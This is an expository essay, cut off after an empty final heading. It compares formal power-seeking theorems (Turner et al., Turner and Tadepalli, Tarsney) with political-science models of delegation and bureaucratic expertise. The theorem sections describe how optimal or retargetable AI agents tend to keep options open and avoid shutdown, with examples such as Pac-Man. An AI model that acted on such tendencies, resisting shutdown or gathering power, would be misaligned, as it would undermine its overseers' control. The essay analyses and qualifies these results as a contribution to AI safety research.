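# Power-seeking theorems and delegation models with endogenous expertise: shared assumptions and different conclusions

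## What are the two theories about?

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about planning. They give conditions under which, for most goals an agent could have, its best plan tends to keep more options open. Delegation models with endogenous expertise come from political science and economics. They describe an agent who works for somebody else and may put effort into becoming an expert because experts get more discretion. The expertise is "endogenous" because it results from the agent's choice within the model, whereas older models treated it as given. Researchers worried about advanced artificial intelligence developed the theorems, and scholars of legislatures, firms and government agencies developed the delegation models. Both groups study how valuable it is for an agent to have more options.

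A robot at a junction between two corridors illustrates the first theory. The left corridor leads to one exit and the right corridor leads to three. The robot is programmed to reach one particular exit, and an onlooker who does not know which one has to guess where it will turn. Right is the better guess, with odds of three to one if each exit is equally likely to be the target. This guess does not assume that the robot is programmed to favor corridors with more exits.

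The second theory applies, for example, to an official who has just become responsible for bridge safety. She can spend a year learning how bridges fail, or she can rely on what she already knows. The study is hard, and the pay is the same either way. But the legislature lets knowledgeable officials depart far from the standard rules and keeps the others close to them. She has her own views about how safe a bridge should be, so the freedom to act on them may make the year of study worthwhile.

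### Planning: the robot's problem

The usual mathematical model of the robot's situation is a Markov decision process, which describes a world where an agent acts step by step. It has five parts:

- a set of states, the situations the agent can be in (at the junction, halfway down the left corridor, at an exit);
- a set of actions, the moves available to it;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every state and action. Only the present state and action matter, however the agent got there, and this is what "Markov" refers to;
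- a reward function, which attaches a number to each state and so stands for the agent's goal;
- a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times its face value.

A policy specifies an action for every state. Its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards from following it, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. Suppose that the left exit is two steps away with a reward of 0.8, that one of the right-hand exits is three steps away with a reward of 1, and that all other rewards are zero. The robot collects a reward once, on arrival. At γ = 0.9, the left exit is worth 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.648 and the right one 0.729, so the optimal policy goes right. At γ = 0.7, the left exit is worth 0.392 and the right one 0.343, so the optimal policy goes left.

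Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove their theorems for processes of this kind with finitely many states and actions. They also note that at γ = 0 only the very next state counts. In that case, if rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, two corridors that each begin with a single next state are equally likely to be the right choice, whatever lies further along them, because later options matter only to an agent whose goal depends on later states.

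The idea behind the theorems predates them. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracted the tendency. Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form and name, the instrumental convergence thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

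Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", a word Bostrom thought misleading because it suggests an inner urge that has to be resisted by willpower. People file their tax returns without any drive to do so, because filing avoids trouble that would interfere with most other things they want. The distinction matters for the theorems because critics had objected that fears of power-seeking machines come from picturing machines as people. Turner and colleagues set out to derive the tendency from the structure of the environment alone. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has since used decision theory to examine the thesis for agents with randomly chosen desires.

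### Delegation: the official's problem

A principal is a party that holds authority, here the legislature, and an agent is the party it hands a decision to, here the official. The spatial model of delegation places outcomes on a line. Each party has an ideal point, the outcome it likes best, and is worse off the further the actual outcome is from that point. Outcomes are measured from the principal's ideal point, so that point is 0, and the agent's ideal point is b. In the bridge example, 0 is the level of safety the legislature favours, and b = 1 means that the official favours a level one unit higher.

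The official does not pick the outcome directly. She picks a policy x, say how strict the inspections are, and the outcome is

y = x + ω,

where ω is a shock that covers everything else bearing on the result: the weather, the traffic, the quality of the steel. The shock averages zero. An expert sees ω before choosing x, and nobody else does. ("Policy" therefore has two meanings in the two literatures. In planning it is a whole rule of behaviour, while in delegation models it is a single point on a line.)

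Discretion is the set of policies the principal permits. Gailmard and Patty, in *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), describe it by one number, D, and the agent may choose any policy x from −D to D. At D = 0 the agent must apply the standard policy whatever she knows, and every increase in D adds policies without removing any.

An expert official who could do as she liked would set x = b − ω and get exactly b. The legislature, if it could see the shock, would set x = −ω. With b = 1 and D = 2, three possible shocks work out like this:

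| Shock ω | Official's preferred policy | Policy she picks | Outcome y | Legislature's preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −4 | 5 | 2 | −2 | 4 |

After the mild shock, the limit doesn't bind, so the official chooses the policy she prefers. At ω = −2, it holds her to exactly the policy the legislature would have chosen. At ω = −4, it hurts both of them, because conditions require a far stricter policy than the rules allow. Setting D means weighing the gain in cases like ω = −2 against the loss in cases like ω = −4.

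In these models, the principal relies on limits because it cannot commit to payments that depend on what the agent does, as Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*. They trace the approach to the economist Bengt Holmström, who set it out in his 1978 doctoral thesis and a 1984 paper.

Anesi and Seidmann (2011) describe the standard case in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*. The principal's ideal decision equals the state of the world, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. (Apart from a shift of the scale, the state here corresponds to −ω.) The agent's ideal decision is always b higher, and each party loses the square of the distance between the decision and their ideal. If b is at most 1/2, the principal does best to let the agent take any decision up to a ceiling of 1 − b. If b is larger, the principal does best to ignore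 the agent and take the decision 1/2. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) restates this solution with a short proof.

When b = 1/4, the ceiling is 3/4, and the agent gets her ideal decision in every state up to 1/2. The principal's expected loss is b² − (4/3)b³ = 1/24, compared with 1/16 if the agent were free to choose any decision and 1/12 if the principal decided without her. Letting the agent decide freely therefore reduces the loss by 1/48, and adding the ceiling reduces it by another 1/48 by limiting her upward bias in high states.

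The ceiling falls as b rises, so the agent gets more discretion when its preferences are closer to the principal's. But this result depends on the details of the model. Anesi and Seidmann keep Holmström's preferences but allow only a finite number of states, and in their model a small increase in bias generally does not shrink the permitted set. In *Spatial Models of Delegation*, Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) found that many results in this literature depend on a different assumption, that the amount of uncertainty is the same whatever policy the agent picks. The equation y = x + ω includes this assumption because the spread of ω does not depend on x.

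Choosing the agent is a separate problem from setting the limits. The ally principle is the claim that a principal does best to delegate to the agent whose preferences are closest to its own. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, traces the principle's theoretical foundations to spatial models of the late 1990s and early 2000s, including David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran's work on Congress and papers by Jonathan Bendor and co-authors. In the simplest setting, a fully informed agent with full discretion delivers its own ideal point b whatever the shock, so the principal wants the agent whose b is nearest to 0.

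That argument requires that all candidates know the shock and differ only in their ideal points, and the principle can fail otherwise. Jo also warns against conflating the two problems. In John Huber and Nolan McCarty's model of low-capacity bureaucracies, the legislature gives a more distant agent *wider* discretion but still prefers the closer one.

### Expertise that has to be acquired

Holmström's model assumes that the agent observes the state of the world without effort. Epstein and O'Halloran's models treat bureaucrats the same way, and the legislature delegates because the agency already knows something the legislature does not. Gailmard and Patty list these among several formal models that assume the bureaucracy's informational advantage without explaining where it comes from. Such models take as given an expert with somewhat different aims, so the only remaining questions are whether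 to use the expert and how tight the limits should be.

When acquiring expertise takes effort, the official must first decide whether to acquire it, and the legislature has to take that decision into account. The width of discretion still limits how far an expert can pull the outcome towards b, but it also affects whether the official becomes an expert at all. If the legislature sets D only to control a well-informed official, the official may have no reason to study and so remain uninformed. Gailmard and Patty build their model around this problem, and in it discretion works as a reward only for officials who care about policy.

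Economists have studied the same tension inside firms. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* separates the right to decide from effective control over decisions. It finds that giving the agent more effective control encourages initiative, but the principal loses some control. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) uses the term "delegated expertise" for problems where the agent starts with no private information and must acquire it.

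In these models, giving the agent more freedom does not always lead it to learn more. In a 2005 model by Dezső Szalay, the principal can get the agent to learn more by forbidding the safe middle options, which leaves only options that are risky to choose without information. The effect of freedom on learning therefore depends on which options the principal adds or removes, and a single number such as D cannot capture that.

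### Option value

Option value connects the robot to the official. It is how much better an agent does, on average, when choosing from a larger set of possibilities than from a smaller one. In the corridor example, suppose distance doesn't matter and the reward at each exit is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A single exit is then worth 1/2 on average, the better of two is worth 2/3, and the best of three is worth 3/4, so the second exit adds 1/6 and the third only 1/12. If an agent chooses perfectly and loses nothing by having an extra option, that option cannot lower the best result available to it. The option adds nothing if it is never the best.

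The official's case is similar. Let b = 1 and let ω be 2 or −2 with equal chances. An expert official wants x = −1 after the first shock and x = 3 after the second. At D = 1 she hits her ideal point half the time and misses by 2 the other half, for an average squared loss of 2. At D = 3 she never misses, so discretion beyond 3 doesn't help her. An official who has not learnt ω gains nothing even from the increase from D = 1 to D = 3. She picks x = 1, her best guess, at both levels, and her average squared loss stays at 4.

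Both cases use the same arithmetic, but they average over different kinds of uncertainty. The robot's goal is fixed before it moves, and the averaging covers the goals an onlooker thinks it might have. The official knows what she wants, and the averaging covers a shock that she may or may not have made the effort to observe. Her options also depend on a legislature that can withdraw them, whereas nobody decides how many exits the robot should have.

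Similar formulas may therefore rest on quite different assumptions, so comparing the theories means identifying which assumptions they share and where their conclusions differ.

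## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

Turner and colleagues turn the onlooker's guess about the corridor robot into a set of theorems. The guess was easy because the onlooker could count the exits. In a general Markov decision process, an agent may loop, wait, or reach the same state by several routes, so it isn't obvious what counts as one option. Two parts of an environment may also have no states in common, which makes them harder to compare. Most of the difficulty is in the definitions, and the central proof is short given those definitions.

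### Options and their value

The running example in the paper has eight states. From a start state, the agent can go left, go right, or enter a shutdown state that it can never leave. Going left takes it through an entrance state to a pair of states, here called L1 and L2. Going right takes it through another entrance state to R1 and R2. The agent can move back and forth within each pair. The two sides differ only in that the agent can stay put in L1, R1 or R2 but must leave L2 on the step after it enters.

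A visit distribution gives the number of times a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted the same way as later rewards. At γ = 0.9, an agent that stays at L1 forever makes 10 discounted visits to L1. An agent that starts at L1 and alternates with L2 makes 5.26 visits to L1 and 4.74 to L2. The total across all states is always 1/(1 − γ), which here is 10.

The value of a policy is the sum, over all states, of the visits to each state multiplied by the reward there. The rewards describe the goal, and the visits describe what the agent can do. The theory's option set, F(s), contains every visit distribution available from state s. It has one member at the shutdown state, two at L1 (stay, or alternate with L2) and three at R1 (stay, alternate with R2, or move to R2 and stay there).

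An option is *non-dominated* if some goal makes it the only best one at some discount rate. Alternating between R1 and R2 does not qualify, because the agent does at least as well by staying at whichever of the two gives more reward. Both options at L1 are non-dominated, since alternating between L1 and L2 is the only way to collect a reward at L2.

POWER averages over goals. Take a probability distribution over reward functions r, find the value V*(s, γ) of the best policy for each of them, and compute

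POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − r(s)].

Subtracting r(s) removes the reward of the current state, which the agent collects no matter what it does. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose that the reward at each state is an independent uniform draw, as it was at the corridor exits. At the shutdown state the agent has no choice, so POWER is 1/2, the expected reward of a single exit. At R1 the agent can settle in whichever of two states has the higher reward, so POWER is 2/3. POWER at L1 is in between, because when L2 has the higher reward, the agent can be there only every other step. It equals (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

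The same calculation applies to a state from which the agent can move in one step to any of n states and stay there. The POWER of that state is the expected maximum of n uniform draws between 0 and 1, which is n/(n + 1). A further uniform draw would fall below any given level between 0 and 1 with probability equal to that level, so the expected maximum of the first n draws equals the probability that the further draw falls below their maximum. That probability is n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the largest.

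Going from n options to n + 1 therefore adds 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), so the gains keep shrinking, as they did with the exits. The tenth option adds 1/110 and the hundredth about 1/10,000. The exact fractions depend on the uniform distribution, but for independent draws from any single distribution, each extra draw raises the expected maximum by no more than the one before it.

If an agent is patient, a move it can undo changes its POWER very little. Turner and colleagues show that if two states can each reach the other with certainty in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99. Large differences in POWER come from choices that are hard to reverse, like the choice between left and right in the example.

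### What "most" means

POWER depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal is to stay in the shutdown state, that state has the highest POWER. The claim that R1 has more POWER than L1 therefore covers most distributions over goals, not all, with "most" defined by relabelling.

A relabelling moves rewards between states without changing the environment. For example, swapping L1 with R1 turns a goal that gives a reward of 1 at L1 and 0 elsewhere into one that gives a reward of 1 at R1 and 0 elsewhere. The orbit of a goal is the set of all its relabelled versions. State s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most goals, written POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ), if in every orbit the goals for which s has strictly more POWER are at least as numerous as those for which s′ does. The same definition applies to distributions over goals, with each relabelling applied to the whole distribution.

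This is a weak requirement, as a count in the eight-state example shows. Consider the eight goals that give a reward of 1 at one state and nothing elsewhere. L1 is better than R1 for two of them (the ones that reward L1 or L2), R1 is better for two, and L1 and R1 are equally good for the other four. This tie is enough to satisfy "≥most". R1 does better among the eight goals that give a reward of 1 everywhere except at one state. If that state is L1, an agent that starts there has to return every other step, while an agent that starts at R1 never has to go there. L1 and R1 are equally good for the other seven goals, so R1 is better for one goal and L1 for none.

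The comparison uses the idea of a copy. F(s) contains a copy of a set of options at s′ if some swap of states turns each of those options into an option at s. Swapping L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 turns "stay at L1" into "stay at R1", and alternating on the left into alternating on the right. R1 has both of these options, and it also has the option of settling in R2, which corresponds to nothing on the left.

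By Proposition 6.6, if F(s) contains a copy of the non-dominated options at s′, then POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1. If s also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, then the reverse, POWER(s′, γ) ≥most POWER(s, γ), is false for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

The proof pairs the goals off. Suppose that some goal r gives L1 more POWER than R1, and let φr be the same goal after the swap. Then

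POWER of L1 under φr ≤ POWER of R1 under r < POWER of L1 under r ≤ POWER of R1 under φr.

The middle inequality is the assumption. The last one holds because R1 has a copy of everything available at L1, so after the swap an agent at R1 can do at least as well as the agent at L1 did before. The first inequality follows from applying the same argument to φr, since swapping twice restores the original goal. So φr favours R1. Because different goals have different partners, at least as many goals favour R1 as favour L1.

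### From states to choices

An agent chooses actions, and Proposition 6.9 extends the result to them. Suppose that, at state s, the options that begin with action a contain a copy of the options that begin with action a′. Two conclusions follow for every γ:

- If the agent can't return to s after a′, then a leads to at least as much POWER as a′, for most distributions over goals.
- If the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those actions (or an equivalent one) at s, then a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′, for most distributions over goals.

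The condition in the second conclusion ensures that no other action leads to the states behind a. If one did, swapping rewards between the two regions would change that action's value too, and the pairing could fail. The example meets this condition, so going right tends both to seek POWER and to be optimal.

Exact copies are hard to find in realistic environments, because a single extra step in a corridor can break the match. They are much easier to find if the agent maximizes only its long-run average reward (γ = 1). What happens along the way then doesn't affect the comparison, which depends only on the recurrent state distribution, the long-run share of time that a policy spends in each state. If the agent reaches a state and stays there, this distribution puts all its weight on that state.

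Theorem 6.13 concerns two sets of such long-run outcomes, K and K′, both available from s. Suppose that K contains a copy of K′, and that the remaining non-dominated outcomes share no states with either set. Then

P(some outcome in K is optimal) ≥most P(some outcome in K′ is optimal).

Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state where the agent can settle. If the agent could also settle in a second state, then for most distributions over goals, ending up outside the first state is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in it. If the agent could settle in a third state as well, the reverse statement is false.

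The corollary concerns only where the agent ends up, so the agent may still pass through other states. A robot may cross the centre of a room even though few goals would have it stay there forever. But an agent can't leave shutdown, so a policy that ends up elsewhere must avoid shutdown altogether. Turner and colleagues therefore conclude that agents maximising average reward tend to avoid being switched off, which is their best-known conclusion. They illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man. In a position where going left means immediate death to a ghost, most reward functions make it better to go another way, even though most of them don't resemble the game's actual scoring.

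In the eight-state example with independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, a direct calculation shows that going right is the best choice for about 47% of goals, going left for 29% and shutdown for 24%. Avoiding shutdown is best for an overwhelming majority of goals only when there are many alternatives to it, as in Pac-Man.

### Where these theorems stop

The claim that optimal policies tend to seek POWER is not a tautology, as a counterexample in Appendix B of the paper shows. In a small environment with uniformly distributed rewards and γ = 1, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3. Yet north is optimal with probability 1/3 and north-east with probability 2/3, so for most goals the optimal policy goes to the state with less POWER.

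Such numbers can arise in a simple arrangement. Suppose north leads to three exits, north-east is a shortcut to two of them, and only the exits give reward. A very patient agent goes north if the third exit is the best one, which happens a third of the time, and otherwise takes the shortcut to save a step. Going north-east when the third exit is best loses 1/4 on average, while going north when the shortcut is better loses almost nothing. A third of 1/4 is 1/12, which is the whole difference between 3/4 and 2/3. North therefore has more POWER even though most goals favor north-east, because POWER averages the size of the gains and "most" only counts the goals that gain.

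The count also compares only two states or actions at a time. In the example, L1 has at least as much POWER as shutdown for most goals, and R1 has at least as much as L1 for most goals. It doesn't follow that the whole ranking holds for most goals, because the two comparisons may hold for different goals. Counting also gives every relabelling the same weight, a choice that critics of the theorems dispute.

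The theorems assume a finite environment, optimal policies, and an agent that always knows which state it is in. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that many real tasks aren't fully observable and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They expect the main conclusions to generalise, but say they haven't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

The definition of POWER also depends on optimality. Some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win if you don't know which ticket that is. Appendix C handles such cases by averaging over the policies that the agent knows how to find. Its example has five possible end states, two of which can each be reached only by picking one action from an astronomical number of useless ones. If rewards are uniformly distributed, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that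 has learned to reach three of the end states has 3/4, and one that knows the environment completely has 5/6. The agent gains power by learning, even though the environment stays the same.

Turner has since become much more critical of this work. A note added in May 2023 to the top of his blog post about the results, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, describes the post as "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", alignment being the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. According to the note, the post misrepresents what reward functions do in training. Reward shapes a system as it learns, but the trained system need not have maximising reward as its goal. The note recommends the follow-up paper as more realistic on this point.

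### Agents that do not optimise

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) is that follow-up. It drops the assumption that the agent optimises anything and assumes only that changing a parameter, such as the reward function, would redirect the agent. Let p(X | θ) be the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in the set X when its parameter is θ. The agent's way of deciding is *retargetable* from a set A to a set B if a single relabelling turns every θ for which p(A | θ) > p(B | θ) into one for which p(B | θ) > p(A | θ). The pairing argument then works as before, regardless of how the agent works internally.

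Their simplest example is again Pac-Man. The player either dies to a ghost or survives to eat an apple or a cherry. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. For each assignment, compare the player's chance of ending with a fruit to its chance of ending with the ghost:

| How the player decides | Assignments favouring fruit | Assignments favouring the ghost | Ties |
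|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the outcome with the highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Takes the outcome with the lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Chooses at random, with odds that rise exponentially with utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Chooses at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

A player that seeks the worst outcome survives as often as one that seeks the best. Turner and Tadepalli prove the general version for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes. The result is therefore broad, but it has little to do with ambition or skill. The tendency to survive arises because there are two fruits and only one ghost. The theorem does not cover a player that heads for the ghost whatever its parameter, because changing the parameter does not redirect it.

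The paper also answers a question the earlier one left open, whether a larger surplus of options produces a stronger tendency. If n relabellings redirect the agent from A to B, and they always yield different parameters, then at least n times as many parameters in each orbit favour B as favour A, so at least n/(n + 1) of each orbit rates B no lower than A. With two fruits and one ghost the bound is 2/3, which matches the first row of the table. The expected best of n uniform draws is also n/(n + 1), because both fractions are the chance that one particular item out of n + 1 isn't the largest.

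The theorem can yield opposite predictions depending on what the relabelling moves around. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first actions. Suppose all of them except "down" are fatal. If the parameter assigns rewards to first actions, at least four in five relabellings lead a reward-maximising agent to choose something other than "down", and it dies. If the parameter assigns rewards to the screens the player might see at the end, the agent tends to go down, because a living player can reach far more screens than a dead one. To apply the theorem, one therefore has to know whether the agent's goals concern its immediate actions or their later consequences.

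Redirecting an agent also requires that it be competent enough to pursue the new goal. DQN, an early deep-learning method for Atari games, never learns to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so changing the value of the treasures outside can't get it to go there. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will be easier to retarget, and that training will therefore produce more power-seeking as capabilities grow. They don't see how to apply the theorem to partially observed environments with infinitely many states.

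### Power as a set of lotteries

The results so far for full-length plans mostly concern goals that attach rewards to states and add them up. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) removes that restriction. The agent faces a finite decision tree, in which choices and chance events lead to one of at least three final outcomes. It has a utility function over those outcomes. Each strategy determines a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome, and the agent follows the strategy with the highest expected utility. The option set is now the set of available lotteries. Since the agent may randomise between strategies, any mixture of two available lotteries is also available.

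Tarsney represents ignorance of the agent's goals as a random utility function and places three conditions on its distribution. Swapping utilities between outcomes must leave the probabilities unchanged, every region of possible utility functions must have positive probability, and indifference among all outcomes must have probability zero. A ranking of decision trees is *weakly* convergent if, under every such distribution, the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked tree as the lower-ranked one. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked tree, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

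The main results concern inclusion, interiority and permuted inclusion, and a further result combines the last two:

| Relation | When one tree gives more power than another | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Its set contains every lottery in the other set, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | The other set lies inside its set without touching the edge | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Its set contains a relabelled copy of the other set, and more | Weak |
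| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy of the other set lies inside its set without touching the edge | Strict |

When one set of lotteries contains the other, the larger set is never worse, because it includes the smaller set's best lottery. The proof must also show that the larger set is sometimes better. Because the smaller set includes all mixtures of its lotteries, a flat surface can separate it from any lottery that only the larger set contains. That surface corresponds to a utility function that ranks the extra lottery above everything in the smaller set. Nearby utility functions rank it the same way, and together they have a positive probability. If that probability is q, and the agent tosses a coin when it is indifferent, it chooses the larger set with probability 1/2 + q/2.

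When the smaller set of lotteries lies in the interior of the larger set, every agent that isn't indifferent among all outcomes strictly prefers the larger set. The larger set extends a little way in every direction around each lottery in the smaller set, so the agent can always shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more and still remain inside the larger set.

Permuted inclusion is the closest counterpart to the copies in the earlier theorems. By symmetry, a set of lotteries and its relabelled copy are equally likely to contain the better lottery. Adding more lotteries to the copy can't lower its chances, but it may not raise them. Suppose that going up gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three outcomes, while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into one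 of the lower pair, so going down gives more power. Yet an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second always goes up, and an agent with the opposite preference always goes down. The extra lottery appeals only to agents that would have gone down anyway, so the chances remain even.

Permuted interiority restores the enlarged set's advantage. The space around the copy guarantees that some agents who prefer the original set to its copy will prefer the enlarged set to both, which breaks the tie.

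Gallow objects that, under some definitions of power, the claim that power is useful is true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney accepts that the results on inclusion and interiority are elementary but gives two reasons to care about them. One is that they apply to more familiar aims, such as survival. If a dead agent's future is a single lottery that a living agent could also bring about by doing nothing, then survival gives more power than death whenever the living agent has any other lottery available. The same reasoning applies to free information and, with more idealisation, to money, energy and computing power.

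The other reason is that the results bear on the price an agent will pay. Suppose it can accept the smaller set, or run a risk p of some bad outcome for the chance of getting the larger set. It takes the risk if

p < (u(larger) − u(smaller)) / (u(larger) − u(bad)),

where u(larger) and u(smaller) are the expected utilities of the best lottery in each set. If these are 0.75 and 0.5 and the bad outcome is worth 0, the agent accepts any risk below one third. Under interiority the numerator is positive for every agent that isn't wholly indifferent, so each of them will run some risk to gain power. Under inclusion the numerator may be zero. Some agents will then pay for the larger set and others will pay nothing.

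These relations leave many pairs of decision trees unranked, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. One might hope for a better measure that ranks everything. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can be even weakly convergent, and the proof uses a choice between two trees with the same n outcomes. In the first tree, the agent strikes out one outcome and gets an equal chance of each of the others. In the second, it picks a favourite, which then has probability 3/(n + 2), while every other outcome has probability 1/(n + 2). With ten outcomes, two kinds of agent value the trees as follows:

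| Agent | Strike out one outcome | Pick a favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection against the one outcome it dislikes, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one outcome it likes. A distribution concentrated almost entirely on either type can satisfy all three of Tarsney's conditions, so whichever tree is ranked first, some permitted distribution makes the agent more likely to choose the other. An average like POWER has the same problem. With independent uniform utilities, the best lottery is worth 0.545 on average in the first tree and 0.568 in the second, so the second tree ranks higher. But this ranking depends on the uniform distribution, and a population of easy-to-please agents would almost always choose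 the first tree.

The gaps in the ranking matter less near the top. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so no expected-utility maximiser prefers any other position. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly. Tarsney concludes that the theorems are most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. The theorems may be little help in predicting what an agent will do where many agents hold each other in check and pursuing power is risky or closes off other good options.

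## How can discretion reward an agent for becoming an expert?

The agents in the power-seeking theorems find their options in their environment, whereas an official needs a legislature to grant them. Gailmard and Patty use this dependence to explain why government has any experts. Civil service rules make it hard to dismiss officials who learn nothing or to pay more to those who learn a lot, but a legislature can still reward learning with discretion over policy.

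### The model

The game has two players, a legislature and a bureaucrat, and lasts two periods. Policy works as it did for the bridge official, and each period has a new shock with mean and median zero. Losses equal the distance from the ideal outcome, not the squared distance.

With probability f the bureaucrat is a zealot, who loses |b − y| in each period, where b is greater than 0. Otherwise the bureaucrat is a slacker, who cares only about pay. The legislature knows f but can't tell which type it has hired. Events then unfold in this order:

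1. The legislature sets first-period discretion, D1.
2. The bureaucrat decides whether to become an expert, which costs c.
3. The shock occurs. An expert sees it and a novice doesn't.
4. The bureaucrat picks a policy within the limits.
5. The bureaucrat decides whether to try to stay for the second period.
6. A bureaucrat who tries to stay succeeds with probability p. The legislature then sets new limits, D2(1) for an expert or D2(0) for a novice, and steps 3 and 4 repeat.
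7. A bureaucrat who leaves, or who tries to stay and fails, takes an outside job. A newcomer fills the post with discretion D1 and faces the same choices.

The probability p measures how secure the job is. (One sentence in the paper defines p the other way round, but the order of moves and all the inequalities use it as above.)

A government job pays r and an outside job pays w, with w higher than r in the second period. If government paid more, everyone would try to stay, including slackers. Neither wage depends on expertise. The expertise, such as mastery of the agency's records system or the details of its policy area, is useful mainly inside the agency, so it doesn't earn an official who leaves a higher wage elsewhere.

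This creates what economists call a hold-up problem. The official does the work of learning first and may never benefit from it, either because she loses her job or because her superiors make her use the knowledge for purposes she doesn't share. Gailmard and Patty argue that an expert civil service therefore needs both secure tenure, which protects her job, and discretion, which lets her use her knowledge for purposes she does share.

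They rule out bonuses for expertise by assumption, mainly for realism, since explicit financial incentives came late to the US civil service and remained limited. They add that a bonus would require the legislature to observe expertise, whereas discretion would work even if it could not. In that case the legislature could infer expertise from the decision to stay, because only zealots who had already learned the job would turn down the higher outside wage.

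Three further assumptions simplify the analysis. First, the cost c of becoming an expert exceeds the benefit of using the expertise for one period, but two periods of use might cover it. Second, an uninformed slacker picks the same policy as an uninformed zealot. Third, a zealot hired in the second period becomes an expert whenever first-period zealots do. Gailmard and Patty concede that this behaviour isn't credible in a game that ends after two periods, since the newcomer has only one period to use the knowledge. They defend it as a stand-in for a longer game in which each generation of officials faces the same choice.

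### What discretion is worth with and without expertise

Let φ¹(D) be an expert zealot's expected policy payoff in one period with discretion D, and let φ⁰(D) be a novice zealot's. Both are expected losses with a minus sign in front, so the best possible value is 0. Lemma 3 of the paper lists four properties:

- φ¹(0) = φ⁰(0), so expertise is worth nothing to an official with no discretion.
- φ¹(D) > φ⁰(D) for every D above 0.
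- Neither payoff falls when D rises, so discretion never hurts the official who has it.
- φ⁰ stops rising once D reaches b.

The proof compares a novice, who has to pick a single policy for all shocks, with an expert, who picks a rule that assigns a policy to each shock. An expert can do anything a novice can, because one such rule is to choose the same policy for every shock. At D = 0 only one rule is available, so knowing the shock makes no difference. Increasing D adds rules without removing any. The fourth property holds because a novice's best guess is x = b.

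In their proof of the second property, Gailmard and Patty derive the strict inequality from the fact that the shock varies. This isn't quite enough, because the shock must also be able to change which *permitted* policy is best. For example, suppose that b = 2, ω lies between −1 and 1, and D = 0.5. An expert would like a policy between 1 and 3, so she always picks 0.5, as a novice does, and her knowledge is worthless. In their October 2004 draft, Gailmard and Patty assumed the strict inequality to exclude such cases.

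An example that isn't in the paper shows the sizes involved. Let ω be uniform between −1 and 1, and let b = 0.25. A novice who picks x misses her ideal outcome by |b − x − ω|, which averages (1 + (b − x)²)/2. The best x available to her is b, or D if D is smaller, so

φ⁰(D) = −(1 + (b − min(D, b))²)/2.

An expert's preferred policy, b − ω, is above the upper limit if ω is less than b − D, and below the lower limit if ω is more than b + D. In both cases she goes as far as she may and bears the rest as a loss. Averaging these losses gives

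φ¹(D) = −(max(0, 1 + b − D)² + max(0, 1 − b − D)²)/4.

| Discretion D | Novice's payoff | Expert's payoff | Gain from expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.531 | −0.531 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.500 | −0.313 | 0.188 |
| 0.5 | −0.500 | −0.156 | 0.344 |
| 0.75 | −0.500 | −0.063 | 0.438 |
| 1 | −0.500 | −0.016 | 0.484 |
| 1.25 | −0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

Almost all of the benefit of discretion goes to the expert. Raising D from 0 to 1.25 improves the novice's payoff by 0.031 and the expert's by 0.531. Raising D above 1.25 doesn't help even the expert, because the most extreme policy she could want is already available.

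### When does a zealot stay, and when does she learn?

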